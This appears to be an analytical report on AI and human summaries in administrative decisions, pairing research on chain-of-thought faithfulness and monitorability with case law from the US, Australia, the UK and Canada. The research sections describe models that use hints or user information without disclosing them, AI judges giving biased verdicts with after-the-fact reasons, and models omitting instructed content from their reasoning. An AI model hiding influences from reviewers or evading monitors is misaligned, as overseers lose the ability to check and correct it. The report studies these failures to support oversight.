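The scores so far come mostly from chains of thought, but a claimant or court may see only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the chain of thought with the final answer in 10,506 cases where one of the same 12 models gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. A program searched each text for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

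| Hidden thinking | Visible answer | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the hint | Mentions the hint | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Mentions the hint | Does not mention it | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Does not mention it | Mentions the hint | 48 | 0.5% |
| Does not mention it | Does not mention it | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The 55.4% covers only the cases in which the hint's keywords appeared in the thinking but not in the answer. In another 11.8%, neither text mentioned the hint, so 67.2% of the answers didn't mention it. A reviewer who saw only the final answers would therefore have found no sign of the hint in about two-thirds of these cases, compared with 11.8% for a reviewer who also saw the thinking.

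These figures are rough. "Source", "pattern" and "evaluation" also counted as keywords, and any of them could appear in a long chain of thought for reasons unrelated to the hint. A model could also acknowledge a hint in words that the program didn't search for. Young also counted every answer that matched the hint, including those the model would have given without it.

These problems cannot easily explain such large differences between models. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its chains of thought and in none of its 819 visible answers. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it in the thinking alone in only 19.6% of cases. Models were fairly open about following a professor, mentioning it in both the thinking and the visible answer in 58.8% of those cases. When the hint was an answer obtained without authorisation, they mentioned it only in the thinking in 62.7% of cases.

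This omission doesn't have to be deliberate, since the thinking usually runs to thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) and a short answer has to leave out nearly all of it. Young suggests training as another possible cause, because a model rewarded only for its final answers may learn to keep suspicious-looking remarks out of them while still using the information in its thinking. Either way, an authority that keeps the final reasons but discards the chain of thought will lose most of the evidence that such a hint was there.

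The visible reasoning may also be a poor guide to the decision. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, gave eight models documents containing false statements and varied whether the instructions told a model to rely on its own knowledge. One document called the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki a politician. In two responses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that Seki was an amateur astronomer who had co-discovered a comet in 1965 and taught guitar, yet it went along with the document in one response and rejected it in the other.

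In 71 such pairs, a model reached opposite conclusions about the same question. Without phrases about where the information came from, the reasoning in these pairs was almost as similar (0.784, where 1 means identical) as in pairs that reached the same conclusion (0.817). These scores can miss a single decisive "not", so they may exaggerate the similarity. For models with hidden thinking, the hidden text differed somewhat more between opposite conclusions than the visible reasoning did, though mainly because of Gemini.

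### Influences that arrive through a tool

In the standard experiment, the hint is part of the user's question. A model deciding benefit claims would more likely get its summary from another program. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models to see whether the source of the hint makes a difference.

In one of their scenarios, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model receives information suggesting that the user is liberal or conservative. The same text appeared either in the user's message or as the output of a tool the model had apparently used, such as a search of the user's e-mail. Among answers that followed the user's preference, the researchers counted how often the chain of thought stated an intention to tailor the answer to it.

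All 15 models stated this intention less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. The gap was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 points for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling a model that someone would monitor its reasoning changed its gap by at most 7 points. Asking it to say where relevant information came from narrowed the gap for seven models, but in some cases mainly because the model stated the intention less often when the information was in the user's message.

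The test was demanding because a chain of thought that mentioned the user's politics did not count as disclosure unless it also stated an intention to act on them. A second AI evaluator also gave every model a higher score than the first did, but both evaluators' scores showed less disclosure when the information came from a tool.

Every model also disclosed its tailoring more often when a short summary stated the user's preference than when the model had to infer it from raw e-mails, notes or browsing history. An AI decision maker may therefore be more likely to mention in its reasoning what a summary states outright than what it only implies through tone or order. But Gema and colleagues studied models that adapted to a user's opinions, so the same percentages may not apply to evidence about a claimant.

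### AI judges and misleading labels

Companies and researchers use AI models as judges to grade or compare texts, and some agencies might use them to check summaries. These models produce reasons for their verdicts, so researchers can test them much as Spamann and Klöhn tested human judges.

*The Silent Judge* (2025) had AI judges compare two responses, one labelled as written in 2025 and the other in 1950. The judges consistently favoured the one labelled as newer, with a shift of 16% for GPT-4o on creative writing and 4% for Gemini. None of their explanations acknowledged any of the labels tested, including the dates. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), which studied more models, found that open-weight judges occasionally mentioned such labels, while closed models mentioned them less but were no less biased.

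In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open-weight models compare summaries of the same document. In most experiments, one AI model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so there was no good reason to prefer either. The researchers labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by older software, then swapped the labels, removed them, or replaced them with a meaningless badge.

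Swapping the labels barely changed the verdicts of judges that received no special instructions, but the explanations changed considerably even when the verdict stayed the same. The researchers had set the models to give the same output for the same input, so these differences were not random variation. Tapwal and colleagues score the change at about 0.75 to 0.81, where 0 means identical explanations and 1 means maximally different ones. That seems too high to take literally, since by their formula two explanations of one verdict would have to be nearly opposite in meaning. Still, the result suggests that a judge can write a new justification to suit a label without changing its verdict.

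The researchers then told the judges which labels were correct. The judges changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts, depending on the model, although the summaries were the same. Some of this may reflect a general readiness to revise an answer when given new information, rather than a reliance on labels in particular.

Asking the judges to reason through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding made little difference, and 76% to 82% of verdicts still changed. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, judges that reasoned through this list moved further towards the padded version than judges given no list, so longer and more orderly reasons came with more bias.

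Another procedure worked much better. The judge first wrote notes on each summary with supporting quotations, could not edit them, and had to base its scores and verdict on the notes alone. Only 5% to 22% of verdicts changed when the judge was given the correct labels. These judges also correctly called most of the equivalent summaries a tie. The procedure is similar to the one that helped Liu's human judges, who wrote their reasons before deciding. An agency could ask a model deciding benefit claims to do the same.

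### Sufficient, necessary and complete

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes more exactly what these experiments measure. Reasoning is faithful if the prompt (P), meaning everything the model receives, affects the answer (A) only through the chain of thought (C), written P → C → A. It is unfaithful if some of the prompt's influence goes directly from P to A.

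They set three requirements for the chain of thought. It is *sufficient* if someone could predict the answer from it, so that H(A | C), the remaining uncertainty about the answer, is low. It is *necessary* if changing it would change the answer. It is *complete* if the prompt adds almost no information about the answer beyond what is in the chain, which they write as I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.

Suppose an AI model decides 200 benefit claims and writes the same chain of thought for each, weighing the claimant's normal gait against their reported pain. It refuses 70 of the 100 claims that carry a risk flag and 50 of the 100 that don't. The reasoning is incomplete, because someone who knew which claims were flagged could estimate the chance of refusal more accurately than someone who had only read the reasoning. The reasoning may well still be necessary, since the model might decide differently if someone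 deleted the sentence about gait.

Completeness matters most to a reviewer looking for hidden influence. The reasoning in a well-argued refusal can be sufficient, and the model may have relied on every step, but the reasoning may still omit another influence. Jia and colleagues treat the unmentioned hint as the prime example of incomplete reasoning.

Their formula misses some of these cases. I(P; A | C) can't exceed H(A | C), which is zero when the reasoning fully determines the answer, so such reasoning counts as complete no matter what prompted the model to write it. If the flag made the model write only about the claimant's normal gait and steady improvement, the refusal would follow from that reasoning and the formula would detect no shortcut. Barez and colleagues define a complete explanation more broadly, as one that includes all the critical causes of the conclusion. A reviewer needs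 explanations that are complete in this sense, but even those could include only what was in the prompt, not a letter that the summary had left out.

The narrower definition has the advantage that researchers can measure it without planting a hint. Jia and colleagues tested their measures on two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, which other AI systems had scored at 89.4% and 54.3% for mentioning hints. Most of the measures they relied on ranked the models in the same order as those scores, but one measure of necessity reversed it. They also trained models in ways that discouraged the shortcut, and those models more often revealed in their reasoning that they had used a hint or cheated on a coding task. The most reliable measures require access to a model's internal workings, so an agency that rents a closed model would need the model's developer to run them.

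### Does a harder task make the reasoning more revealing?

A model's stated reasons can be worth reading even when they are imperfect. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that monitoring a model's reasoning will miss some misbehaviour, as every known method of oversight does, but is promising enough to use alongside the others. If a model writes in its chain of thought that it plans to cheat on a test, its developers get a useful warning, even if the model leaves other things out.

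Guan and colleagues (2025) measure this usefulness as monitorability, which they define as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a model's behavior, such as whether a hint influenced it. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, they report that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor, and that even a weak monitor does better with access to them. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), concludes that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than checking only actions and final answers.

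Emmons and colleagues (2025) explain why hint tests may be too pessimistic. A model can copy a professor's answer without working anything out, so its chain of thought may rationalise an answer it already had. If a task is too hard to solve without written steps, the model has to write out reasoning that a monitor can read. On this view, monitoring would fail on easy tasks but succeed on hard ones, where a capable model could do the most damage.

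*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) provides evidence on part of this question, namely whether a model's written steps affect its answer. The study took correct chains of thought, changed one step (turning a 2 into a 7, for instance), deleted everything after it and made the model continue. If the model still reached the right answer, the altered step had not determined the result. Gemma-2-9B gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic problems, 22.3% on general knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. Changing only numbers gives a cleaner comparison, and it led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases on the harder arithmetic. So the written steps had more effect on the answer when the task was harder for the model.

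But reasoning steps can affect an answer without including everything else that affects it. Bürger and colleagues tested this by having models diagnose thyroid disease from a patient's details. They looked at cases where a model had less than a 1% chance of diagnosing correctly without written reasoning, so the reasoning could not have been a rationalisation of an answer the model already had. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers in these cases, but this influence almost never appeared in the chains of thought.

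Sex can be a legitimate clue to a diagnosis, so these answers were not necessarily biased. They show that a model can need written reasoning for one part of a task and still be influenced by something it doesn't write down. For example, it might have to convert laboratory values into familiar units step by step, then adjust for the patient's sex or age in a single unwritten step. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when the influence itself requires a long stretch of reasoning. The influence probably required such reasoning in the few earlier experiments where models needed written steps and monitoring worked almost perfectly.

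Monitoring should therefore be better at catching an elaborate plan than a simple nudge. A model sabotaging a benefits system over many steps would probably have to write down some of the plan, but it could refuse a flagged claim slightly more readily without writing anything about the flag. The flags, tone and order of a machine-assembled input are mostly simple influences like this, so the model's reasoning might not reveal them even when the case is difficult.

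### Models that need to write less

The argument from necessity also depends on models continuing to need written reasoning. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that they need it less than before. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. The institute's blog post on the findings, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), draws on tests the institute runs before developers release their models.

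One test measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing any working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take strong competition-level students about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested managed problems that take about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate analysis covering more kinds of task, puts the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same authors had previously forecast, based on models up to April 2026, that the figure could pass seven minutes by 2028.

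An official may spend only a few minutes on a two-page summary of a benefit claim. Although benefit claims differ from maths problems, a model that can solve, without writing anything down, maths problems that take a person 40 minutes could plausibly reach a decision on that summary without needing to write out its reasoning. Its chain of thought could then be the kind of after-the-fact explanation that Emmons and colleagues associated with easy tasks.

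The institute also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The test covers only models explicitly told to omit something, and the report gives no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. Still, a public authority could realistically encounter such an instruction. If the supplier of a decision tool told the model not to mention risk scores, the chain of thought might omit them even when they had affected the result, and a reviewer who didn't have the instructions would see nothing odd.

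OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra also reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, according to The Stack, a technology news site. In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI had found that further training by trial and error did not materially reduce monitorability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reports that such training can make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning, and that stronger underlying models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Models with these abilities won't necessarily hide anything, but the researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

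An agency could use a smaller model that reasons at greater length. Guan and colleagues found that such a model could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, although it cost more to run. The extra cost might be worth paying for routine benefit claims, which don't need the most capable model available. The agency would also have to store the longer reasoning and give it to reviewers, since most of the hints in Young's experiment never appeared in the final answer.

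## What does the law require of a decision made from someone else's summary?

Ministers and agency heads decided cases from staff summaries long before software produced them. Some people who lost those cases went to court over what the summaries had left out, so judges had to decide what a summary must contain and how far a court may go to find out what the decision maker read.

### Who has to consider the evidence?

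In June 1933, the US Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum fees that firms selling livestock, called market agencies, could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The law entitled the agencies to a "full hearing" first. An examiner had taken the evidence, and the agencies alleged that the Secretary had signed the order without hearing or reading any of it. The trial court refused to examine that allegation.

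In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back so that the trial court could find out whether the Secretary of Agriculture had held a proper hearing. The Court held that the Secretary's own account of the procedure did not settle that question. "The one who decides must hear," the judges wrote, meaning that the decision-maker must consider the evidence and arguments. An examiner could still take the evidence, and subordinates could sift and analyse it.

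The Secretary then testified about how he had reached the decision. In 1938 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the order anyway, because the agencies had never had a fair chance to contest the government's proposed findings. When the Secretary reopened the matter, he sent the agencies the original findings, which summarised the evidence, and let them respond. A benefits agency could likewise send claimants the summary before deciding. The claimant in the invented case might well have noticed that two pages about their health did not mention their rheumatologist.

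### The missing uranium deposit

The leading case on an incomplete summary comes from Australia. According to Wentworth's *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd* (1986), a case note, the mining company Peko-Wallsend and its partners had found a rich uranium deposit on land that Aboriginal people were claiming. At a commissioner's public inquiry into the claim, the company's representative was vague about the deposit's location and left the impression that it was in the middle of the exploration area. It was actually in the eastern corner, which the commissioner recommended granting to the claimants. The grant would let the land's traditional owners veto mining there, but the commissioner thought the company had relatively little to lose.

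The company then told the minister where the deposit really was. After two changes of minister, the department gave the new minister a summary of undecided land claims that mentioned neither the deposit nor the company's letters. He approved the grant, and in 1986 the High Court of Australia ruled unanimously against him.

The judges first concluded that the minister had to consider any harm that a grant might cause, because the statute required the commissioner to comment on it, and that he had to use the latest information the department held. The summary had omitted that information. Chief Justice Gibbs accepted that ministers may rely on summaries and that trivial omissions don't matter, but held that a minister who relies entirely on a summary that omits an important fact he is "bound to consider" has not considered it. Justice Brennan said a decision maker must have in mind the facts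 that "give shape and substance to the matter".

A reviewer who compared the summary only with the commissioner's report could have missed the problem, because the report also did not show that the deposit was on the land. The correction was in letters that arrived after the report. A reviewer has to compare the summary with everything the authority holds, including later material.

### A 28-page version of a 213-page file

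In 2019, Australia cancelled the visa of Joseph McQueen, a US citizen with a partner and children in Australia, because he did not pass the "character test" in its migration law. McQueen asked the government to reverse the cancellation. The 213-page file of representations and related material included his handwritten request, letters from his family and a parole board's finding that he would not pose an unacceptable risk to the community. The department gave the minister the whole file, a 13-page summary and 15 pages of draft reasons for refusing.

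The minister signed draft reasons stating that he had considered McQueen's representations and supporting documents. The courts found that he had read only the department's 28 pages. Someone reviewing only the stated reasons would have had no cause to doubt that he had read the documents.

Two lower courts held that the minister had to look at McQueen's representations himself. The minister had chosen to decide personally, so McQueen could not ask a tribunal to decide the case afresh. McQueen was also trying to persuade the minister, and his plea about his children might have made a different impression in his own handwriting.

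In *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024), all seven judges of the High Court of Australia held that a minister may read only a summary if it is "accurate and contains a full account of the essential content". They accepted that the original papers might make a different impression but did not think this made the decision unlawful, since every summary loses some of the original. Five of the judges added that the lower courts, which had required the minister to read some of the file, had never made clear how much. McQueen lost because he did not identify anything that the summary had got wrong or left out.

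The other two judges wrote separately that the person challenging a decision must identify what the summary failed to convey and show that it was important enough. They listed differences that would not be enough, including subtle changes in emphasis, typed text instead of handwriting, and some loss of tone or emotional impact.

Under this test, the claimant with the missing letter would have a good argument, because a court could well regard the rheumatologist's evidence as essential content. If the summary had instead mentioned the letter after a paragraph on "steady improvement", the claimant would probably lose, because the complaint would be about emphasis. Most of the changes in tone that researchers have measured in AI summaries would also count as emphasis. The judges excluded emphasis because a court that asked how persuasive the original papers would have been would come close to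 deciding the case itself, which is the minister's job. As a result, the test doesn't cover some differences that can change a decision.

The test is also less protective than it may sound, because the judges added that even leaving out one of McQueen's points would not necessarily have made the decision unlawful. But they recognised that some material cannot be summarised. One example, from an earlier case, was a submission containing photographs. A minister who saw a summary without them might not have considered the submission properly.

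### Does it help if the officials knew?

In English law, ministers take something into account only if they know about it themselves or someone draws it to their attention, for example in a briefing. In *R (National Association of Health Stores) v Department of Health* (2005), a challenge to a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal rejected the kind of argument an authority might use to defend an incomplete summary, that its staff knew the missing facts. The UK Supreme Court has approved the rule, and the High Court restated it in a 2021 judgment published by BAILII.

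In Australia, by contrast, the law treats what the department knows as the minister's own knowledge. Australian judges have used this rule against a minister who had read an incomplete summary. The minister in the uranium case counted as knowing about the deposit, and so had failed to consider a fact that was legally before him. In England, a minister with the same summary would not have known about the deposit and so could not have considered it. If the minister was required to consider the deposit, the decision would fail under either rule.

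The law does not require a decision-maker to consider everything that officials leave out of a summary. In the case reported in Local Government Lawyer's *Judge rejects legal challenge over £27.4bn roads programme*, the UK Department for Transport argued that its officials had taken climate targets into account when the minister set the programme. Its fallback arguments were that the minister did not have to consider the targets and that the programme's effect on them was too small to matter. The judge confirmed that the officials' knowledge was not enough, but the campaigners still lost.

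Campaigners had more success against a planned road tunnel near Stonehenge, which the transport secretary approved in 2020. The High Court overturned the approval on two grounds in *Save Stonehenge World Heritage Site Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (2021). According to the law firm Burges Salmon (2021), one was that the minister had received only a summary of the environmental statement and the heritage report, although his advisers knew the documents themselves.

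The government approved the scheme again in 2023, after a briefing that gave the minister web links to documents. The Court of Appeal's *Save Stonehenge v Secretary of State for Transport Press Summary* (2024) reports that the judges found the briefing and the links legally sufficient, rejecting the campaigners' argument that they were inadequate. Links are easy to add to an AI summary too, and they help an official check the source, but they don't show whether the official did so.

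### Who could compare the summary with the file?

Each of these courts asked, in broad terms, whether the summary was accurate and complete on the points the decision maker had to consider. Answering that requires comparing the summary with the source record. The mining company had written the letters about the deposit, so it knew what the summary lacked. The Stonehenge campaigners had taken part in the inquiry and could work out which heritage evidence had not reached the minister. McQueen had the material to make the comparison but found no important omission. In all three cases, the court also had the papers the minister had received.

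A benefit claimant may have neither the summary nor the records needed to check it. If the agency collected the medical records directly from doctors, the claimant may not know that the rheumatologist's letter exists. A claimant who knows about the letter but hasn't seen the summary can point only to the fact that the stated reasons don't mention it, which is weak evidence that the summary left it out.

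McQueen's brief was also unusually easy to check. According to the Federal Court of Australia, which first heard the case, the department attached an index of the relevant material. The summary also gave the locations of particular representations in the file. These references help a reader check what a summary includes, but not find what it omits. An index of the whole file could help with omissions, because it would list a rheumatologist's letter on pages 61 and 62 whether or not the software had used it.

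Courts recognise how much ministers depend on their staff. AUSPUBLAW's *Departmental advice in ministerial decision making* explains that ministers cannot read all the material for every decision the law gives them. Brennan acknowledged in the uranium case that a minister's view of a case depends largely on the department's view of it. The law allows that influence as long as the important facts reach the minister.

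### Why courts don't question the decision maker

A court could ask an official what he read and why a document made no difference. The stockyard agencies did this after the Secretary set the disputed fees again in 1939. Their lawyers questioned him at length about what he had discussed with his staff and how he had studied the record, which ran to 1,340 printed pages and thousands of pages of exhibits. They emphasized that he had not followed a memorandum from one of his officials that favoured the agencies.

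In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order and ruled that the Secretary should never have been questioned. It compared him to a judge. A losing party cannot make a judge testify about how carefully he read the exhibits, and the Court thought that allowing this would destroy judicial responsibility. It wanted courts and agencies to respect each other's independence in the same way.

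The rule also has practical benefits. If officials expected lawyers to question them about every internal memorandum, their staff might stop putting frank objections in writing. Important officials could also spend much of their time in court.

Courts may lose less through this rule than it seems, since officials, like the shoppers in the stockings experiment, may not know what influenced them. But whether an official opened the file is a simpler question, and courts may be able to check it in a computer log. The court didn't separate the two questions in its 1941 ruling, where it also objected to questions about the "manner and extent" of the Secretary's study of the record. This makes the duty from the 1936 case hard to enforce, because the person who decides must consider the evidence but usually can't be asked whether he did.

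Documents can still raise doubts about what an official considered, but people reading the same documents may disagree. Justice Roberts, dissenting in 1941, compared the new findings with those from 1933 and noticed that almost every cost figure was the same to the fourth decimal place, although business conditions had changed. He concluded that the Secretary had plainly not considered the changes. The majority noted that the new findings discussed the changes, including the growing number of animals that arrived by truck. In its view, the Secretary had considered the agencies' higher costs and decided that customers should not have to pay for them.

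### When the stated reason is contrived

US courts make an exception to the rule against probing an official's motives if there is a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. The best-known recent example is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. His stated reason was that the Department of Justice needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

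But internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for another department that would ask for it. The Justice Department made its request only after Ross had contacted the Attorney General. The Supreme Court found that the evidence before Ross could have justified adding the question. But by five votes to four, it ruled that the only reason he had given seemed contrived, and sent the decision back to his department.

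The reasons alone would not have exposed this, because enforcing voting rights is a plausible use for citizenship data. The challengers needed the internal papers, which were hard to get. The Supreme Court thought the trial judge had ordered evidence from outside the official record too early, but it accepted the order because the record had since grown by more than 12,000 pages. The Court had also blocked the challengers from questioning Ross himself.

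The judges distinguished Ross's case from the usual one, in which an official has unstated reasons as well as genuine stated ones. They did not require officials to disclose every influence on a decision. A decision by a prejudiced benefits official who also believed the medical evidence was weak might therefore stand, unless a separate rule, such as a ban on discrimination, applied.

The exception would be even less help to the claimant whose letter went missing, because the official had no secret motive and a search of their emails would find nothing suspicious. The claimant would need the two-page summary, which might be hard to get under the US rule if the agency treated it as an internal working paper.

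## How have courts reviewed decisions with software-assembled inputs?

The Australian judges who ruled on the uranium deposit case could read the summary that had omitted the deposit. Judges reviewing Canadian visa refusals usually can't see what the officer saw on screen, because the immigration department (IRCC) deletes it. Since 2022, Canada's Federal Court has had to decide in a series of cases how much this gap in the record matters.

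### What Chinook does

IRCC developed Chinook in 2018, as applications for temporary visas and permits were increasing. According to the Federal Court (2024) in *Mehrara v. Canada*, the spreadsheet gathers an applicant's details onto one screen and offers the officer ready-made reasons for refusal, which the officer can adapt. Officers can open the application documents while they use it.

IRCC denied that Chinook is AI and told a parliamentary committee in 2022 that officers don't have to use it and still review everything an applicant submits. A sample study in December 2020 had found efficiency gains of 18–30% at overseas offices, which IRCC attributed to less waiting for slow systems and a shorter review time for each application. Less waiting wouldn't harm applicants, but the overall figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from officers reading less.

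### The test case that settled nothing

An officer refused Abigail Ocran's study permit application in December 2020. When an applicant goes to court, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) must supply a certified tribunal record, which contains the documents behind the decision. The records in Chinook cases did not include the software's spreadsheets because IRCC had not kept them. According to Prehar's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, IRCC filed an affidavit in Ocran's case to try to resolve whether this made the record deficient.

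The Federal Court (2022) ruled against Ocran without resolving the question of the record. The judge decided that she needed to show enough money for both years of her course, not just the first. According to Christian (2022), in *Canada Study Permit Litigation*, IRCC had wanted judicial approval for Chinook and never got it. IRCC acknowledges that the court left the question of the record open and that Ocran had not challenged the tool, but it still cites the case to support its view that refusals prepared with Chinook are as defensible as any others. The case is weak support for that view because nobody in it argued otherwise.

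### "Process over substance"

Majid Haghshenas did challenge the tool, arguing that Chinook was AI made by Microsoft and that no refusal prepared with it could be reasonable until someone explained how machine learning had replaced human input. Prehar notes that nobody briefed the judge on how Chinook works and that the government did not rebut these claims. The judge's remark about AI-assembled input is therefore poor evidence about Chinook. The ruling matters because the judge thought it made no difference whether the remark was true. The Federal Court (2023) said that an officer had made the decision, that the court had to assess whether that decision was fair and reasonable, and that to hold otherwise "would elevate process over substance".

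There is a good case for this. Suppose two officers refuse identical applications for identical, sound reasons, one after reading the papers and the other after reading a spreadsheet. It would be odd for a court to overturn only the second refusal. Courts also overturn an unreasonable refusal whatever caused the mistake, so the applicant doesn't have to find out whether the officer or the software was at fault. And visa applicants submit most of the source record themselves, so unlike many benefit claimants, they know what the officer should have seen.

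But the court also relied on the presumption that an officer has considered all the evidence. Haghshenas pointed out that he had returned to Iran after trips to France, the United Arab Emirates and Turkey, and that his wife and children would not be coming with him to Canada. None of this appears in the officer's notes, but the judge declined to reweigh the evidence. The presumption depends on the evidence having reached the officer's attention, which a bad summary would prevent.

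Two months later, in *Raja v. Canada*, the Federal Court rejected a similar challenge from Afzal Raja, who wanted to open a restaurant in Ontario. The judge found that Raja had no evidence that Chinook had made his case unfair, and added that the tool is not intended to assess evidence or make decisions.

The officer wrote that Raja was not listed as a current director in his company's articles of incorporation, but the articles did list him. The judge called this a minor error because the officer still couldn't work out from the papers how much of the company Raja owned. There is no evidence that Chinook caused the error, and people also misread documents without software. Still, a false statement about a document in the file would be a good reason for an investigator to ask what was on the officer's screen.

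### Ready-made reasons

Applicants did better when they challenged the stated reasons. In one week of June 2023, Justice Grammond overturned two study permit refusals (*Safarian* and *Khosravi*) because their stock sentences did not fit the applicants' circumstances.

Kimia Khosravi, who had trained as an engineer and earned an MBA, left the oil and gas industry to work in tourism. She wanted a one-year diploma in hotel and tourism management so that she could build a resort on her family's land in northern Iran. The officer replied with three standard sentences: she already had a higher qualification, the course looked redundant, and it cost too much. Justice Grammond thought one more sentence might have been enough to explain why hotel management was redundant for an engineer turned tour guide. Because the officer gave no such explanation, he concluded that the officer "simply did not consider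 the facts".

The notes also suggested to the judge that the officer had picked out a few facts, ticked the matching boxes and so generated the reasons. The Federal Court (2023) could not tell whether Chinook had caused this, but the judge warned that if such a tool gives an officer a "truncated vision" of an application, the decision may well be unreasonable.

Reasons review and record review both worked as they should here. A generic sentence is easy to spot next to a detailed, unusual application. A language model could easily have written reasons for refusing her that mentioned the oil industry, the MBA and the resort, and the problem would have been harder to spot. The judge's best clue was that the reasons were crude, and better software could remove that clue without making officers any more attentive.

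### Mehrara: a win without the spreadsheet

The Federal Court examined Chinook most fully in Fatemah Mehrara's case. Mehrara, a chemical engineer from Iran, had run a production business until the pandemic halted it. She applied to study for a master's in management in Canada. In her study plan, she explained which skills she lacked and how learning them would help her set up a new workshop. She would bring her son, and her husband would stay in Iran.

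The officer doubted that the applicant would return to Iran. The officer wrote that travelling with her child weakened her ties to the country, and that the course was not a "logical progression" for someone already self-employed. Justice Battista found both reasons inadequate. The officer had not explained why taking one close relative and leaving another behind made her less likely to return, and the doubts about her career contradicted detailed evidence that the officer never addressed. The judge sent the case to a different officer.

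So Mehrara won on the mismatch between her evidence and the officer's reasons. Her lawyers had also attacked Chinook, arguing that it had restricted the officer's freedom to decide, that the certified record was incomplete without the tool's output, and that in Chinook cases courts should stop presuming that officers have considered all the evidence. They filed a 1,105-page affidavit from William Tao, an immigration lawyer who researches these tools. The government wanted the judge to strike out the whole affidavit, but he kept the useful parts and ignored the argumentative ones.

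The judge then rejected each part of the challenge. He found the claim about the officer's freedom speculative, and it relied partly on a disputed estimate of how long the officer had spent on the case. He also kept the presumption, but made it easier to overcome than it had been for Haghshenas. He said it shouldn't be hard for an applicant to overcome when the evidence is important, and that if the reasons don't analyze that evidence, that can be enough to show the officer didn't consider it.

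Justice Battista spent more of the judgment on the missing documents. Canadian courts had overturned earlier decisions when a document the applicant had submitted was missing from the certified record, since no one could be sure it had reached the decision maker. Justice Battista distinguished those cases because the record here included the applicants' own evidence and lacked material that the officer had seen and the court had not. A court can order an authority to produce such material only if it is relevant, and relevance depends on the error the applicant alleges. Mehrara's main complaint was that the reasons did not fit her evidence, and he wrote that, beyond the evidence and the reasons, "[n]othing more is necessary for effective judicial review, in this case."

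He went through three kinds of Chinook material:

- Working notes are like the sticky notes an officer might put on a file, and the final reasons replace them. A court reviews the reasons an officer gives, so passing thoughts are at most marginally relevant. The judge feared that judicial review would become unworkable if courts had to go through them.
- Risk indicators alert officers to trends or particular concerns. The field in Mehrara's file was marked "N/A", and the officer testified under cross-examination that she did not know what the indicators were. They had therefore played no part.
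- The spreadsheet itself only arranged information from the main case system, along with the notes and any risk indicators.

The reasoning about risk indicators is convincing on those facts, but the reasoning about the spreadsheet has a gap. The evidence showed that everything in the spreadsheet, apart from the working notes, was also in the main case system. It is therefore unlikely that the spreadsheet contained invented facts about Mehrara, but it could have omitted something important that was in the case system. The two-page benefit summary would pass the same test, because every sentence in it comes from the 80-page file.

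The judge limited his finding to Chinook "in its current iteration", which in his view did not rework or characterise the evidence. A generative AI summary does both. If IRCC relied on *Mehrara* to defend a refusal like Kémy Adé's, in which the department disclosed using generative AI, the applicant's lawyers could fairly reply that the ruling was about a different kind of tool.

### Why applicants can't get the evidence they need

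Mehrara's lawyers had not asked the court to order IRCC to produce the Chinook material, because they thought there was nothing left to produce. The judge considered the request anyway, but their difficulty shows how the rules fit together:

1. An applicant who blames the software must show that it affected the decision.
2. The best evidence would be what the software showed the officer.
3. The court will order IRCC to hand that over only if it is relevant to the error the applicant alleges.
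4. Without it, the applicant can usually point only to a mismatch between the evidence and the reasons.
5. If there is a clear mismatch, the applicant wins and the court doesn't need the software's output. If there isn't, the applicant has little basis for claiming that the output is relevant.
6. In any case, IRCC deletes it every day.

Tao admitted in his affidavit that he did not know whether Chinook still showed officers information about historical trends. The judge concluded that this missing information raised no concern. An applicant's expert can hardly give better evidence when only the department knows what its screens contain.

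This circularity didn't affect Mehrara, because she won, but it hurts applicants whose refusals appear well reasoned. If an officer found a real defect only because a risk indicator had prompted a closer look, the applicant would have no mismatch to challenge. The notes in the main case system might reveal the indicator, but it would be much harder to learn how it affected the officer.

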